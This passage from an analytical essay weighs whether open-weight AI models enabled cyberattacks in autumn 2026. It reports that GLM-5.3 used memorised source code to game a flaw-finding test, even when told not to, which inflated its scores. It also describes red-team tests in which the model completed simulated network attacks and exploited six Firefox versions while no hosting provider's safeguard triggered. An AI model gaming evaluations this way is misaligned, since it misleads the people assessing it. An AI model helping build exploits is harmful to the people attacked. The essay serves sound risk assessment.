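The four days between Amazon's first sightings and the announcement are a small example of reporting delay. On 18 October, someone reading the news would have thought nobody was exploiting PHP. The delay was short because maintainers, researchers and cloud companies were all watching PHP.

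The absence of mass exploitation gives some support to Saxe's argument that attackers already had enough ways into most networks and that new flaws would add little. It also supports people who stress the value of fast defence. The two explanations are hard to separate because defenders worked so hard that week. The Internet Archive's repair is better evidence for the claim in the technology companies' July letter that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves.

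### What the model could do during the quiet

At the end of October, two groups published tests that bear on why September was quiet. Irregular, which tests the security of AI systems, tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required a chain of steps across a network, so an early failure would block all later steps. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although the tasks were not identical.

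Counting a scenario as complete after one success is fair if an attacker can easily keep trying. On a real network, each failed attempt could alert the defenders, so the score may overstate the usefulness of a model that succeeds once in many attempts. Still, GLM-5.3 sometimes carried out an entire attack in the simulations, which is much closer to real harm than finding a flaw in a file of code.

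Irregular also found a reason to doubt the flaw-finding scores. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, either for an early clue or to support a finding it had already made. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, and that ability would not help an attacker find a new flaw. Closed models also draw on memory, so the problem affects absolute scores more than the comparison between models.

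Epoch AI's experiment was closer to a real attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. The cost per version was $1,000, but the researchers spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including a realistic offline copy of the target and preliminary tests.

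The reasoning behind the rule of three also applies to an unbroken run of successes. If the six versions were independent trials, six successes in six would put a 95% lower bound of 61% on the share of such releases that GLM-5.3 could compromise. But the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, so the next six versions may be considerably harder to compromise.

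Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The researchers' failure is still useful evidence, because they were competent, well funded and trying hard. It is much stronger evidence of the limits on what a similar team could have done with GLM-5.3 that autumn than the lack of reported attacks on Chrome users in those weeks.

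The first of the Firefox versions came out on 17 September, in the middle of the quiet period on which Lambert bases his inference. Someone with GLM-5.3 and a modest budget could probably have attacked Firefox users at that time, so the quiet cannot have been due to a complete lack of ability. Either nobody tried, or attempts failed outside the laboratory, or some succeeded and nobody noticed.

Lambert suggests that attempts might fail because a browser flaw is only one step in a longer operation. The attacker still has to bring victims to a prepared website and profit from what they steal. This is a fair point about attacks on many people, but it applies less to espionage, where a single victim may be enough.

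The experiment also suggests that hosting companies may not notice misuse. The researchers used hosted copies of GLM-5.3. No provider, including Z.ai, refused a request, and no request triggered a safeguard. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions were otherwise "indistinguishable from those of a real attacker". If hosting companies missed a project that went on for weeks, the lack of reports from them about other customers is weak evidence that those customers behaved well.

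### Lambert's second post

Lambert returned to the subject as more disclosures came out. In the 25 October podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), he and his colleague Florian Brand set out to discuss whether they had been wrong about open weights and what would change their minds. Five days later, he wrote that he largely stood by his earlier post but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he was not a security expert.

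He mainly conceded that he should have defined "fine", by which he had meant that society would muddle through a costly and difficult change in how people make software. Readers who had not expected any turbulence could reasonably think that "fine" understated it, and he gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had spoken of a new era of instability rather than a catastrophe. He thought technology companies had been forced to work much harder to keep people safe, but he did not think that "public infrastructure is actually going down".

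That definition improves on the first post, since outsiders can check whether a power grid or a payment system has stopped. It also limits what he can claim, because a year in which spies copied the files of a hundred companies or fraud rose sharply would still count as fine.

Lambert was similarly careful about the news that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had just paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He did not count this as a sign that AI was causing new harm, because the industry has a long history of large thefts. This is the right way to treat a type of crime that was already common, and it applies to his opponents' evidence as much as to his own. He also read reports of overworked security teams as a sign that "the system" was working, but they may equally be a sign that it was close to its limit.

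### One standard for both sides

People who expected Mythos-level open weights to cause immediate and obvious chaos should have become much less confident by 6 October. The PHP flaws don't support their forecast, because researchers found them with closed models and then repaired them. Forty days were also long enough to test a forecast of weekly disruption.

Lambert's case also fails when he extends it beyond that forecast to an April leak of Mythos and to undated warnings. The warnings he quoted were too vague to be refuted so quickly. That vagueness is a fault, but it doesn't make the opposite view correct.

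Some forecasts from the same months are easier to check. Jyn gave the software industry a year from September 2026 to repair its systems. Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference in mid-October predicted that the internet would become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months, and that some feared people would have to assume any connected phone was compromised. Forty quiet days are at most about a fifth of that period, so they could hardly have counted against the forecast. By October 2027 it should be clear whether the conference forecast was right, provided that someone defines "hostile" beforehand.

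The evidence about GLM-5.3 itself also improves with time. Assuming the same 30% detection probability and six-month delay, if no misuse is observed between the release and 5 December, the upper bound would fall from about 890 incidents a year, based on the first forty days, to about 160. That would still be too high to reassure a company worried about espionage.

By then, attackers could choose a stronger model. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro had promised to release its weights by 4 November, and its early scores suggested to Ament and colleagues that it might be better than GLM-5.3 at attacks like those on Firefox. By 3 December it was the best model that anyone could download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), but its misuse record covered at most about a month. Even if no serious incidents were observed in that month, the upper bound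 would be about 35 a year if every incident came to light at once, and nearly 1,500 with the same allowance for missed and late reports.
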